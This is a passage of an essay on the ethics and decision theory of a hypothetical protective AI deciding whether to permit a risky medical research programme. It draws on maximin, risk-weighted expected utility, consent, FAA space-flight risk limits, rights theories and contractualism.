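The maximin rule ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. In *Maximin*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020) calls it in general "a terrible idea" for regulatory policy because it is likely to reduce well-being. He makes exceptions, such as cases where the worst outcomes are very bad and not improbable.

Maximin is most attractive when nobody can assign probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* suggests that this could justify aggressive measures against global warming if the worst cases are catastrophic and scientists cannot say how likely they are. The rule is harder to defend when preventing the worst case means giving up something of great value. Biologists' proposal to halt work on mirror bacteria comes close to the ideal case for maximin, since the possible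 harm is enormous, its probability is very hard to estimate, and people would give up little. Sunstein's 2024 essay *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* says that AI may be another source of Knightian uncertainty. He has not settled what regulators should do about such uncertainty, and he describes the essay's closing paragraphs as a "mildly desperate" request for help, especially from decision theorists.

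Sunstein's *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) defends a more moderate rule of taking precautions against worst cases when catastrophe is possible. It gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and some probabilities are unknown. Only the last is a reason to depart from expected value, because the first two are reasons to correct human mistakes, which a well-designed AI might not make.

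Sunstein is much more critical of stronger versions of the precautionary principle. He argues in *Paralyzing Principle* that every option carries risks, so taking precautions against all of them would rule out every option, including doing nothing. In *Au-delà du principe de précaution*, Sunstein (2010) calls the strong principle incoherent because the regulation it requires creates risks that the principle also condemns.

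A protective AI would face this problem with every decision. Maximin cannot settle whether to permit the medical programme, because the worst outcome is extinction either way. Even if the AI forbids the programme, an asteroid or an engineered pathogen could still kill everyone, and the research might have helped to stop the pathogen. Maximin would favour forbidding the programme if the worst result of doing so were that 2,000 patients a year die.

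The AI could instead choose whichever option made extinction less likely. This rule would usually identify a choice, but it is no longer maximin, since it depends on probabilities. An AI following it would also accept any sacrifice, including permanent surveillance of everyone, for the smallest reduction in risk, so it would not tolerate any level of risk that it could reduce.

### When survival could be worse than extinction

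Risk aversion makes an AI more protective of humanity only if extinction is the worst thing that can happen. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers futures that might be worse than extinction. He compares leaving a large sum of money unspent, giving it to a charity that lowers the risk of extinction, and giving it to one that works towards a painless end for humanity. Each charity can change the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000.

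Pettigrew measures the value of a future in years of blissful human life, with a year of the worst suffering counting as minus one. The last column uses Buchak's rule with r(p) = p^1.5, which Pettigrew considers only moderately risk-averse.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight under Buchak's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years | 10^19 | 1,000 in 100 million | 3 in 100 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 99% | about 98.5% |
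| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | about 1.5% |
| A billion miserable years | −10^19 | 10 in 100 million | 15 in 100 million |

The long happy future is 100 times as likely as the long miserable one, but Buchak's rule gives the miserable future about five times as much weight as the happy one. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely in proportion. Expected value therefore favours the charity that protects humanity, by about a billion blissful years, while the risk-averse rule favours the charity that works towards human extinction. On these figures, the recommendation changes at a k of about 1.4.

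An AI that squared the probabilities would be well past that point. If extinction were the worst outcome it considered, the AI would count the medical programme's accident as a loss of 1,600 lives and forbid the programme. If it also considered Pettigrew's miserable future, it would count the chance of the accident in the programme's favour.

Many people will take this as proof that something in the argument is wrong, and Pettigrew stays agnostic about the conclusion. The mistake may be the assumption that a billion years can be as bad as they can be good. A happy future might contain art and science whose value goes beyond the pleasure they give, while a miserable one would contain no matching extra evil. Pettigrew calculates that at a k of 1.5, this would reverse his result if it made the happy future more than 2.5 times as valuable. At a k of 1.6, even an eightfold increase would not be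 enough.

The chance of lasting misery matters more. If it were one in a billion instead of one in 10 million, the much more likely mediocre future would outweigh it, and even an AI that squared the probabilities would protect humanity. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply to Pettigrew, argues that risk aversion need not recommend extinction in any case, because reducing the future's dangers directly might be better. A donor may doubt that this is possible. A protective AI would have much more power to prevent a lasting tyranny, though someone might also use it to establish one.

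Before choosing whether the AI should try harder to avoid extinction or a permanent tyranny, somebody must decide whether any future that humanity might survive to see would be worse than extinction. Neither limiting total existential risk nor making the AI more risk-averse settles which outcome it should try harder to avoid.

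## Deciding whose attitude to risk the AI acts on

Under Buchak's weighting, whether the AI permits the medical research programme depends on k, which sets how much extra weight the AI gives to the worst outcome. The AI permits the programme if k is below 1.25 and forbids it if k is higher. Reasonable people could choose values above or below 1.25, and no further fact about the programme would show which of them is right, so an AI that acts for all of them has to take its value of k from somebody.

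### Standing in for users or for designers

Self-driving cars and nursing robots make decisions on people's behalf but bear no moral responsibility themselves. Such a machine might stand in for its user, or for whoever would otherwise have made the decision, or it might stand in for the designers and regulators who control how thousands of copies behave. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) calls the difficulty of choosing between them the moral proxy problem.

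In Thoma's main example, an automated rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma expects many human coordinators to choose the certain rescue, and sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. A risk-neutral machine would take the gamble even if the chance of saving three were only 34%.

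A designer decides how the centre will act every time. Over 100 independent choices, always taking the certain rescue saves exactly 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, with a chance below 0.5% of saving fewer than 100. Insisting on the certain rescue seems unreasonably cautious when the choices are taken together. Buchak's weighting also switches to favouring the gambles when they are grouped, as it did with the package of coin flips. If the AI squares the probabilities, one gamble is worth 0.75 lives, but 100 together are worth about 142.

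People treat money in a similar way. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) points out that many people would refuse a coin flip that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails, but would be more willing to accept 100 such flips. The 100 flips gain $12,500 on average, with about a 7% chance of an overall loss.

Whose perspective the AI takes can affect how many people die. Thoma imagines a self-driving car that has a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian if it stays in its lane, and a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car if it changes lanes. Many drivers might stay in lane to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane would kill about 300 people, while changing lanes would kill about 200.

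Thoma finds good reasons on both sides. Where reasonable people disagree, designers and governments should perhaps leave the choice to individuals, for example by giving each car an adjustable risk setting. But designers settle thousands of cases at once, and cautious settings would almost certainly lead to more deaths. In a shorter article for the London School of Economics, Thoma suggests that the right answer may vary with the context.

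Engineers usually adopt the designers' perspective without discussing it. They assign a score to each outcome and build the machine to maximise the expected score, which makes it risk-neutral. If the score counted every life equally, a protective AI built this way would permit the medical programme, even though nobody had deliberately chosen a k of 1.

### Whether the argument carries over to extinction

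Thoma's examples are accidents that kill a few people at a time, and the extension to extinction is our inference. Pooling risks makes risk neutrality attractive because good luck in some cases offsets bad luck in others. This works for the programme's volunteers: if their deaths are independent, the yearly toll will nearly always be between 900 and 1,100. Squaring the probabilities therefore raises the weight of those deaths only from 1,000 to about 1,018, while it doubles the weight of the extinction risk from 800 to 1,600.

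The verdict on a thousand medical programmes is still the same as on one, even if their accidents are statistically independent. When a rescue fails, only the people at that accident die, but if one programme caused human extinction, everyone the other 999 had saved would die too.

Thoma's argument also relies on the riskier policy being almost certain to do better. A single medical programme already meets that condition, since it leaves more people alive in 9,999,999 years out of 10 million. It would still do so with a net gain of only 200 lives a year, although the 800 expected deaths from the accident would far outweigh that gain. Over enough rescues, the option with the higher expected value becomes almost certain to do better. But a policy that carries a remote chance of extinction can be almost certain to do better and still have the lower expected value, so taking the designers' perspective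 is not in itself a reason for risk neutrality.

A protective AI could therefore be risk-neutral about ambulances and road safety while its attitude to extinction risk was still undecided. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, observes that differences in attitude to risk matter most in one-off choices and in choices whose worst outcome is far worse than the others. Choices that risk extinction are extreme cases of both.

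Letting each person choose their own setting, as neighbours can with their cars, is not possible either. Everyone lives with the same probability of human extinction, so the AI needs a single attitude to risk for everyone.

### Finding out what people's attitudes are

In a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán describe two ways to give an AI an attitude to risk. In the proxy model, the AI represents its user and copies the user's attitude. In the off-the-shelf model, the AI is a tool that developers offer in a few versions, each with a fixed attitude, and users pick one, much as savers choose a pension fund.

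Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate the off-the-shelf model with figures from the broker Charles Schwab. Between 1970 and 2014, $10,000 would have grown to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio, with a maximum loss of 14%, and to about $892,000 in an aggressive one, with a maximum loss of 44%. Savers can choose sensibly between these portfolios because they can see the track record. People choosing a protective AI can't compare records of past human extinctions in the same way, because there are none in any record that someone is alive to read.

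The proxy model depends on measuring people's attitudes to risk, which economists often do by offering choices between lotteries. In a 2002 experiment, Holt and Laury gave people ten pairs of lotteries, with the riskier one becoming more attractive down the list. Depending on the condition, between 56% and 81% of participants kept choosing the safer lottery for longer than a risk-neutral person would. But people were more cautious with real money than with imaginary money, and they became more cautious as the stakes rose only when the money was real. Holt and Laury later reviewed the field and found that even the ranking of people from most to least cautious changed with the method used to measure caution.

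After reviewing studies like these, Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that people's general descriptions of themselves and records of what they have done are better guides to their attitudes to risk than their choices among lotteries. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, asking people how willing they were to take risks was a fairly reliable measure, as was asking whether they smoked and how many traffic offences they had committed.

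The better methods are also less precise. Rating your willingness to take risks at 4 out of 10 doesn't give a value of k, and small differences in k can change the verdict on the medical programme. Attitudes also vary between areas of life such as health and finance, with correlations of about 0.5 in the German data. Nobody has a record of personal decisions about extinction. It is even harder to discover which attitudes would best serve people's deepest values.

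Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer the off-the-shelf model, partly because it needs only broad categories and lets developers exclude reckless attitudes. For a protective AI, someone would still have to pick one version for the whole world.

An AI might instead infer people's attitudes from what it knows about them. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tried this with two small language models and 400 personal profiles written by another model. When they asked directly about each person's attitude as an investor, one model labelled 44% of the men and 4% of the women risk-loving. But when that model chose between gambles and certain sums as each person would, its choices implied almost identical attitudes for men and women.

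This fits the case against lotteries, but the people were fictional, so nobody can check which answers were right. The direct answers may be little more than stereotypes, since the model labelled 94.5% of the women risk-averse. Liu and colleagues then trained the models to match each person's attitude, using answers to the same direct question as targets. Such training can make a model more consistent without making it more accurate about real people.

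### Choosing for people whose attitudes are unknown

Buchak proposes that when we choose for someone else, we should use their attitude to risk if we know it. If we don't, we should assume "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason", because nobody could then complain that the choice was too risky. Buchak's example is a driver who discovers that the rear seatbelts are broken. The driver would need the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but not to repair the belts and arrive late.

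Buchak suggests that a reasonably cautious person gives the worse half of outcomes at most roughly five times as much weight as the better half. If the weighting has the form p^k, that limit is a k of about 2.6. Maximin goes too far because it gives no weight to the chance of doing well.

Buchak applies the rule to future people, whose attitudes we cannot know. In a simplified example, unlimited carbon emissions bring a 5% chance of a climate disaster, which has a value of −10,000 for future people. If there is no disaster, they bring a benefit of 500. Limiting emissions lowers the chance of disaster to 1% but gives up the benefit. The expected values are −25 for unlimited emissions and −100 for limits, so a risk-neutral planner would choose unlimited emissions. With a k of 2.5, the scores are about −764 and −248, so a planner using that k should choose limits.

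For the medical programme, greater caution raises the number of patients that the research must save before the AI permits it.

| Attitude | k | Cost of the extinction risk, in lives | Patients the programme must save each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 1 | 800 | 1,800 |
| Break-even for the programme | 1.25 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Squared probabilities | 2 | 1,600 | 2,600 |
| Buchak's rough limit | about 2.6 | about 2,100 | about 3,100 |

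Clatterbuck and colleagues object that Buchak counts the harm of exposing people to a loss but not the harm of depriving them of a gain. An overcautious financial adviser also deprives clients of something they value. Treating losses as more important from the start already assumes risk aversion. Buchak admits not knowing why the two harms should differ, but thinks the rule matches how people ordinarily judge such choices. The rule is easy to accept in the seatbelt example because the passengers lose only a little time. But if the AI forbids the medical programme, 2,000 patients a year die, and they could reasonably complain that it was too cautious.

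The rule is even harder to defend when the AI acts for a group. Buchak considers, without endorsing it, a version that lets the AI take only risks that every member of the group would accept. One very cautious person could then block the programme for 8 billion people. Buchak concedes that this may be too cautious, since it ignores everyone else's attitude.

Pettigrew's alternative is to average everyone's attitudes to risk, giving extra weight to cautious people. Suppose everyone is either risk-neutral or at Buchak's limit. With equal weights, the AI would forbid the medical programme if more than about 16% of people were at the limit. If the attitudes of people at the limit counted double, about 9% would be enough. Averaging stops a single person from deciding for everyone, but a fairly small minority still could.

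Mogensen (2024) argues in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that applying a shared risk attitude to a group's total welfare does not properly respect its members. Respecting them would mean considering each person's own prospects. *Rank-weighted utilitarianism and the veil of ignorance* (2020) similarly objects that Buchak's wider theory can lead to choices that everyone affected would reject.

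The medical programme shows how this can happen. Suppose everyone outside the programme is equally likely to be among the 2,000 people it saves. Each of them then has a 1 in 10 million chance of dying in the accident and a 2.5 in 10 million chance of being saved. Anyone who cared only about surviving the year would want the programme, however cautious they were, because it raises their chance of surviving. But an AI that squared the probabilities and counted total lives would forbid it. People who also care whether humanity survives could still object to the programme.

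Mogensen also doubts that Buchak's rule can cover future people when the choice affects who will exist. To judge a gamble by a person's own attitude, the AI has to know how well off that person would be in every outcome, and someone who is never born is neither well off nor badly off. Some philosophers say that a person who never exists has a welfare of zero, which Mogensen finds as incredible as saying that logic has a temperature. If Mogensen is right, the AI can defer only to the attitudes of people who will exist whatever it decides, and would need another reason to be cautious for later generations.

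## Separating the risks people take from the risks they impose

An average of everyone's attitudes to risk ignores whether each person agreed to take the risk. In the medical research programme, the volunteers have accepted a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year, but nobody asked the outsiders whether they accept their much smaller risk. The outsiders face an imposed risk, which is a risk that comes from someone else's activity and that they have not agreed to. A protective AI that took consent seriously would judge the two groups' risks by different rules.

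### What consent can cover

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over people against their will only "to prevent harm to others". This harm principle rules out forcing competent adults to be safe for their own good. About 1,000 volunteers will die each year, but on Mill's view their deaths give the AI no reason to close the programme. It could still warn the volunteers, argue with them and plead with them to reconsider.

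Mill gives the example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an official may pull him back, because he presumably does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is dangerous but not certain to collapse, the official should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or too distracted to think. Mill extended the same freedom to groups whose members take part with "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent".

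Modern research ethics requires much the same. Volunteers must understand the risk, join without undue pressure and be competent to decide. Consent to the medical programme could fail on any of these counts. A volunteer who stays for 30 years runs a total risk of about 3%, but may have agreed to a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 without working out the total. Another may have joined because no other job would feed their family. If only 1% of the volunteers had not validly consented, that would be 10,000 people, of whom about ten would die each year. The AI could improve the consent procedure without closing the programme.

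A person's consent covers only the risk to their own life. If a climber dies in a fall, their family may grieve, but they survive. An activity with any chance of causing extinction can never be a private matter for its participants, however willing they are, because the same accident would kill everyone else. The volunteers can accept the 1 in 10 million risk for themselves but not for strangers, and nobody can accept it on behalf of future generations.

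### How American law divides the risks of space flight

The United States already separates chosen from imposed risk in its rules for commercial space flight. Under the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, a company may carry a passenger only after describing the risks in writing and receiving written consent. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Space Flight Requirements* (2006), the company must disclose every known hazard that could kill or seriously injure the passenger, warn that there are also unknown hazards, and explain that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. After a chance to ask questions, passengers sign a statement that they understand the risk and are flying voluntarily. The consent rules contain no separate test of competence.

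Passengers also receive the historical record. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's *U.S. Human Space Flight Safety Record* (2025), 20 of the 1,360 people who had flown by December 2025 died or were seriously injured, about 1 in 68, though 18 of the 20 were on government vehicles. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026) reports that no tourist has died on a commercial mission, although a pilot died in a test flight in 2014. In Mondaq's *FAA’s informed consent rules leave space tourists flying blind*, critics complain that companies describe identical risks so differently that passengers form very different ideas of the danger.

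No rule sets a maximum risk for passengers. Congress has barred the FAA from regulating their safety until 1 January 2028, with few exceptions. For example, the FAA may restrict a design feature that has already caused a serious injury or a dangerous incident. It also regulates crew training, because crews help keep the vehicle from harming the public. The arrangement is based partly on respect for passengers' choices, but the Congressional Research Service explains that Congress also wanted to give a young industry time to develop with fewer regulatory burdens.

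The FAA does limit the risk to people who are not involved. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria*, a launch may expose any one member of the public to at most a 1 in a million chance of death or serious injury. The expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the whole public must not exceed 0.0001. The same limits apply to each reentry. Workers at neighbouring sites, who have at least chosen to work near rockets, may each face a chance of up to 1 in 100,000.

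Another rule covers what the FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) calls high consequence events, such as accidents with multiple casualties. A company can satisfy it by being able to abort the flight, or by showing that any foreseeable failure would cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties. That calculation assumes the failure has happened, however unlikely it is.

| Who is at risk | American limit for space flight | Medical programme, per year |
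|---|---|---|
| People who consent | none | 1 in 1,000 for each volunteer |
| One member of the public | 1 in 1 million per launch | 1 in 10 million |
| The whole public | 0.0001 expected casualties per launch | 800 expected deaths |
| The public, if a foreseeable failure happens | 0.001 expected casualties | 8 billion deaths |

The medical programme is well within the limit on risk to each person, but it exceeds the limit for the public as a whole by a factor of 8 million. To meet that limit, its yearly chance of causing extinction would have to be below 1 in 80 trillion. The programme passed Britain's nuclear limits but fails this American one because the American limit applies to the total number of expected casualties.

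Space companies may also prove that a vehicle is reliable enough. The SpARC, an industry committee that advised the FAA on its rules, notes that a company would need about 87,000 flights without a failure to show with 50% confidence that the failure rate is no more than 8 in a million. By the same statistical standard, the medical programme would need about 7 million years without an accident to show that its yearly risk was no more than 1 in 10 million, so its safety case would have to rest on theory.

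These limits apply to each launch, so they do not cap the yearly total. *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris* (Head, 2026) reports that Elon Musk hopes for as many as 10,000 launches a year of SpaceX's Starship by 2030. If each launch were exactly at the limit, the expected number of casualties would be one a year, and reentries could add another.

Until June 2026, the FAA capped the risk that falling rocket debris imposes on airline passengers without their consent. It allowed no more than 6,412 aircraft a year to cross the outer parts of the zones where debris might fall. That limit gave the agency 95% confidence that debris would cause no fatal accident in 80 years, which works out to about a 1 in 10 million chance of a fatal accident per crossing. The FAA has now removed the cap, although aircraft still may not enter the most dangerous parts of the zones.

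The rules may soon change again. *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (Jspace News, 2026) describes a proposal for vehicles that fall out of orbit uncontrolled. Instead of calculating expected casualties, companies could show that the vehicle would break up enough to make multiple casualties unlikely. The FAA says this would be equally safe and is accepting comments until 9 December 2026.

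### The trouble with a small enough risk

The harm principle does not settle what the AI should do about imposed risk, because most imposed risks never harm anyone. Forbidding them all would rule out driving, and *Risk Ethics* argues that it would make human society impossible. A person's right against harm might instead lapse when the probability of harm is low enough, but nobody has proposed a credible way to derive the threshold. It also seems wrong to use the same threshold for a medicine and a firework display, since the medicine does so much more good.

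The FAA has considered linking its risk limits to benefits. It suggested to the SpARC that each mission's limit could depend on how much the rocket can carry, within a yearly risk budget for the whole industry based on the industry's value to the nation. Some members were intrigued, but the committee did not agree on any approach. It did ask the FAA to consider raising the current limits, which are more than 15 years old and might hold back a growing industry.

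A budget based on national value would count benefits but ignore who receives them. A farmer under the flight path bears the risk whether or not the rocket carries anything the farmer will use.

### Paying for the risk, or for the ban

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, argued that nobody may violate a person's natural rights for the sake of a greater total good. He admitted that actions which only risk violating a right "pose serious problems" for his position (quoted by a research project at Stockholm University). If a 50% chance of killing someone violates their rights, it is hard to say how small the chance must be before it no longer does.

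One solution is to let people impose risks on others as long as they compensate anyone they harm. This works tolerably for minor damage, such as a broken fence. For worse harms, Nozick objected that people would live in fear, and those who escaped injury would not be compensated for it. He concluded that society may prohibit some risky activities but must compensate the people whom the prohibition puts at a disadvantage. His example is a driver with epilepsy who might never have hurt anyone. If others ban this driver from the roads to make themselves safer, they should help pay for the driver's taxis.

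Nozick used the same principle to justify a minimal state. As the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains, the dominant protection agency in a region may stop outsiders from enforcing their own justice because doing so endangers everyone else, but it must compensate those outsiders. A protective AI that banned risky research would be in a similar position. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, holds that Nozick's argument fails at every step.

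Extinction would leave no victims, heirs, insurers or courts, so the programme would have to pay people in advance for bearing the risk. At a value of $10 million per statistical life, each outsider would get $1 a year, but many would refuse that price. In the pill experiment by Chanel and Chichilnisky, about half the subjects turned down $220,000 for a one in a billion risk of death. The programme's risk is 100 times larger, so people like them would want more than $22 million each. If half the world felt that way, the total would be $88 quadrillion a year, hundreds of times the world's economic output.

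If the AI banned the programme instead, it could compensate the researchers for their lost work but not the 2,000 patients a year who would die without the research, just as it could not compensate the victims of an accident. Nozick might reply that nobody has a right to be rescued, so nobody owes these patients anything. That reply is weaker here than it would be if the AI had merely declined to fund the programme, because a ban would forcibly stop volunteers from helping patients who want their help.

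### A right against harm or against risk

In *Imposing Risks* (1986), the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson asked whether people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others at all. Someone who lights a gas stove puts the neighbours at a tiny risk of dying in an explosion. If the stove doesn't explode, it is unclear whether the neighbours have lost anything they had a right to.

Thomson's *The Realm of Rights* (1990) describes a man who comes home and flips a light switch, as he does every evening. Through coincidences nobody could have predicted, this causes an electrical flash next door that badly burns his neighbour. Thomson held that the man infringed his neighbour's right even though he was not at fault. On this account, whether someone infringes a right against harm depends on what actually happens. Thomson doubted that people also have a right against risk itself.

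For the medical programme, this would mean that the researchers infringe no outsider's right in 9,999,999 years out of 10 million. In the remaining year they would kill everyone and so infringe everyone's right. The AI has to decide before it knows which kind of year is coming. A right against harm alone cannot guide that decision, so the AI would also need a principle about how likely an infringement is allowed to be.

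If people have a right against risk, the programme infringes 8 billion rights every year. That need not make it wrong, because Thomson distinguished infringing a right from violating it, which means infringing it wrongly. A person who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard infringes the owner's right but does nothing wrong. The programme might also be permissible if it did enough good, but it would be difficult to say how much is enough.

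*Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) tries to solve this by weighing the rights of both sides, because people forbidden ever to endanger anyone would have hardly any freedom to live their own lives. The project at Stockholm University suggests that the strength of a person's right should depend on their attitude to risk, as a sign of how much they value what the right protects. Cautious people would then have stronger rights against the programme than their neighbours. But since everyone shares the same risk of extinction, the people with the strongest rights might decide for everyone.

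### A fair exchange of risks

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that a risk's expected harm leaves out much that matters. Two risks with the same expected harm can differ in who chose them and who profits from them.

Hansson himself proposes, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, which others may override if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving qualifies because the people endangered by drivers get to use the road too. The exchange can also involve different kinds of risk, and somebody who never drives may still benefit from ambulances and deliveries.

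The medical programme seems to qualify if its findings are available to everyone. The average outsider's chance of being saved is 2.5 in 10 million and the risk from the accident is 1 in 10 million, for a net gain in safety of 1.5 in 10 million. In effect, the programme compensates outsiders with safety instead of money, which avoids haggling over the amount.

Suppose instead that the treatments reach only the richest billion people. The other 7 billion would bear the risk without benefiting, which would be unfair to them. But Hansson's criterion applies to the whole system, so the AI could look for another activity that compensated them. A second programme with the same extinction risk would have to save more than 1,400 people a year among the 7 billion for the two programmes together to work to their advantage. To balance the world's risks in this way, an AI would have to track who imposes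 risks on whom.

People born later fit badly into any such exchange, because the present generation can endanger them but they can never endanger it in return. They would benefit from inheriting the medical knowledge. But if the accident happens, they will never exist, and whether this wrongs them depends on whether the person-affecting view is correct.

### Complaints before and after the event

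The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed a more general test in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Under his theory, contractualism, an action is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. To decide whether a rejection is reasonable, contractualists compare one person's complaint with another's. They do not add up many people's small complaints to outweigh one person's large one.

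Contractualists disagree about what determines the strength of a person's complaint when the harm is uncertain. *Ex ante* views look to the person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, while *ex post* views look to how people actually fare.

Johann Frick defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). He imagines a virus that will kill a million children. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. A parent thinking only of one child's interests might well choose the riskier vaccine, and Frick argues that the same choice is justifiable to every child. On an ex post view, each of the about 1,000 children who will die has a far stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

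The AI can permit the medical programme under the ex ante test if everyone has an equal chance of being saved, because every outsider's prospects then improve. If only some people can benefit, the others have a complaint, but a contractualist must weigh it against the complaints of those who would lose their chance of rescue without the programme.

| People whom the research could save | Change in yearly risk of death for each of them | Change for everyone else |
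|---|---|---|
| All 8 billion | down by 1.5 in 10 million | |
| 1 billion with access to the treatment | down by 19 in 10 million | up by 1 in 10 million |
| 20,000 with a known disease | down by about 1 in 10 | up by 1 in 10 million |

In the last two rows, the people who could benefit have much stronger complaints against a ban than anyone else has against the programme. Ex ante contractualism therefore tends to permit the programme even when Hansson's criterion does not. But the same reasoning would permit a programme that saved only one patient a year from certain death, even if it caused 800 expected deaths, because no one else's complaint would be nearly as strong as that patient's. Frick accepts that contractualism may be only part of morality and that total numbers can matter too.

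The ex ante test also sets no limit on the total danger. A thousand programmes would each improve everybody's prospects, so the AI could permit them all. Together they would lower each person's annual risk of death by 15 in 100,000, but would bring a 1% chance of extinction per century. People who cared only about their own survival would have no complaint, but if they also cared whether humanity went on after them, the test would have to count that concern.

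Sophia Reibetanz argued for the ex post side in *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998). If we know that a policy will leave somebody badly off, that person has a complaint about the full harm, even if nobody yet knows who it will be. This gives the 1,000 children in the vaccine case their complaint. The medical programme is different because, in nearly every year, the accident will leave nobody badly off.

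An ex post view could ignore how unlikely the accident is. Each of 8 billion people would then have a complaint about losing their life as strong as a patient's complaint against the ban. If the side with more complaints prevailed, the AI would have to forbid the programme. But it would also have to forbid much else, since almost any activity could conceivably kill somebody.

An ex post view could instead discount a complaint by the probability that anyone will have it. It is practically certain that some patients will die if the AI bans the research, while the chance that the accident will kill anybody is 1 in 10 million. The AI should then permit the programme, and more readily than on Frick's view. But this view also implies that lightning that was sure to kill 800 people a year would be a far worse danger than the programme, and many people believe the opposite. Ex post contractualism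 can therefore forbid the programme or readily permit it, depending on how it treats a harm that will probably never happen.

Better predictions would weaken the ex ante case as well. A very capable AI might tell from medical records who would ever need the treatments. Many of the 8 billion would then turn out to bear the risk with no prospect of benefit. They would have this objection only because the AI knew more about them.

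### Choosing from behind a veil

The economist John Harsanyi proposed in the 1950s that a fair choice is one a person would make if they had an equal chance of being anybody. Later writers call this choosing behind a veil of ignorance. If the AI used this test, it would not need to know who would benefit from the programme, because the person behind the veil does not know either.

Someone behind the veil, who had an equal chance of being any of the 8 billion people alive and cared only about surviving the year, would count all the deaths together. The programme saves a net 200 lives a year, which raises this person's chance of survival by 1 in 40 million, so they would favour it.

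Unfortunately, people behind the veil also don't know who agreed to take part. If the AI drafted a million people into the programme by lottery, just as many would die, so a person who cared only about surviving would approve of forced experiments as readily as voluntary ones. People behind the veil could be told to value their freedom too, but then somebody would have to decide how many deaths that freedom is worth.

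Frick has a better answer to the draft because he requires a scheme to be justifiable to each person at every stage, including after the lottery. Once the AI has drawn the names, each conscript faces a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, which is 4,000 times the average outsider's gain of 2.5 in 10 million. The conscripts can reasonably object at that point. The volunteers face the same risk, but they gave up that objection when they agreed to take it.

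### One refusal among eight billion

Under a rule of unanimous consent, the AI would permit a risk only if everyone exposed to it agreed. Any one of them could block it, so nobody could complain that others had risked their life without their agreement.

With 8 billion people, such agreement is practically impossible. If each person had only a one in a million chance of refusing, about 8,000 people would refuse. Even odds of everyone agreeing would require each person's chance of refusing to be below about 1 in 12 billion. Some would refuse by mistake, and others to extract a payment, since a single holdout could stop research that billions wanted. About a quarter of the world's people are children under 15, and most of them cannot give valid consent to such a risk. Their parents can speak for them, but the children themselves would still not have consented.

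Requiring everyone's consent also favours whatever happens without an agreement. One person's refusal stops the programme, but the patients who would die as a result have not agreed to a ban. If the AI also needed everyone's consent to ban the programme, it could neither permit nor forbid it.

Supporters of the rule can answer that the disease kills the patients, while the researchers would kill the victims of an accident. Most people feel that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and that distinction may justify stricter limits on the programme than a simple count of lives would. But an AI that enforced the ban would not be a bystander, because it would be using its power to prevent a rescue, for the sake of outsiders whose own chances of survival the programme improves.

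James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock suggested in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that people who would never all agree on a particular decision may still all agree on the rules for making decisions, because they do not know whom each future decision will favour. They might unanimously accept a constitution that lets less than unanimous votes settle everyday matters. A rich person who gains from one research programme and a poor person who gains from another might both accept a common risk budget, even though each would have vetoed the other's programme.

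This makes agreement more likely, but among 8 billion people somebody would still refuse. Some people would want no human-made extinction risk, and others would want no AI with the power to forbid anything. Whether or not the AI enforced the budget, it would be imposing that choice on people who had rejected it.

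## Asking the public

No risk budget could win the consent of all 8 billion people, but one might win the support of most of them. Under democratic choice, experts would estimate how likely each danger is, and the public would decide how much danger is acceptable. The argument for this division is that the second task is a question of value, on which experts have no special authority. Two people can agree on every figure in the medical research programme and still disagree about permitting it, because only one of them cares about people who do not yet exist.

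In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) complain that academics who study existential risk have answered such questions on everyone's behalf. They call the field's dominant outlook the techno-utopian approach and describe it as a combination of strong longtermism, total utilitarianism (which seeks the greatest possible sum of well-being) and transhumanism (which values the development of beings beyond present-day humans). They suspect that few people hold all three views, and cite a survey in which less than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family that includes utilitarianism.

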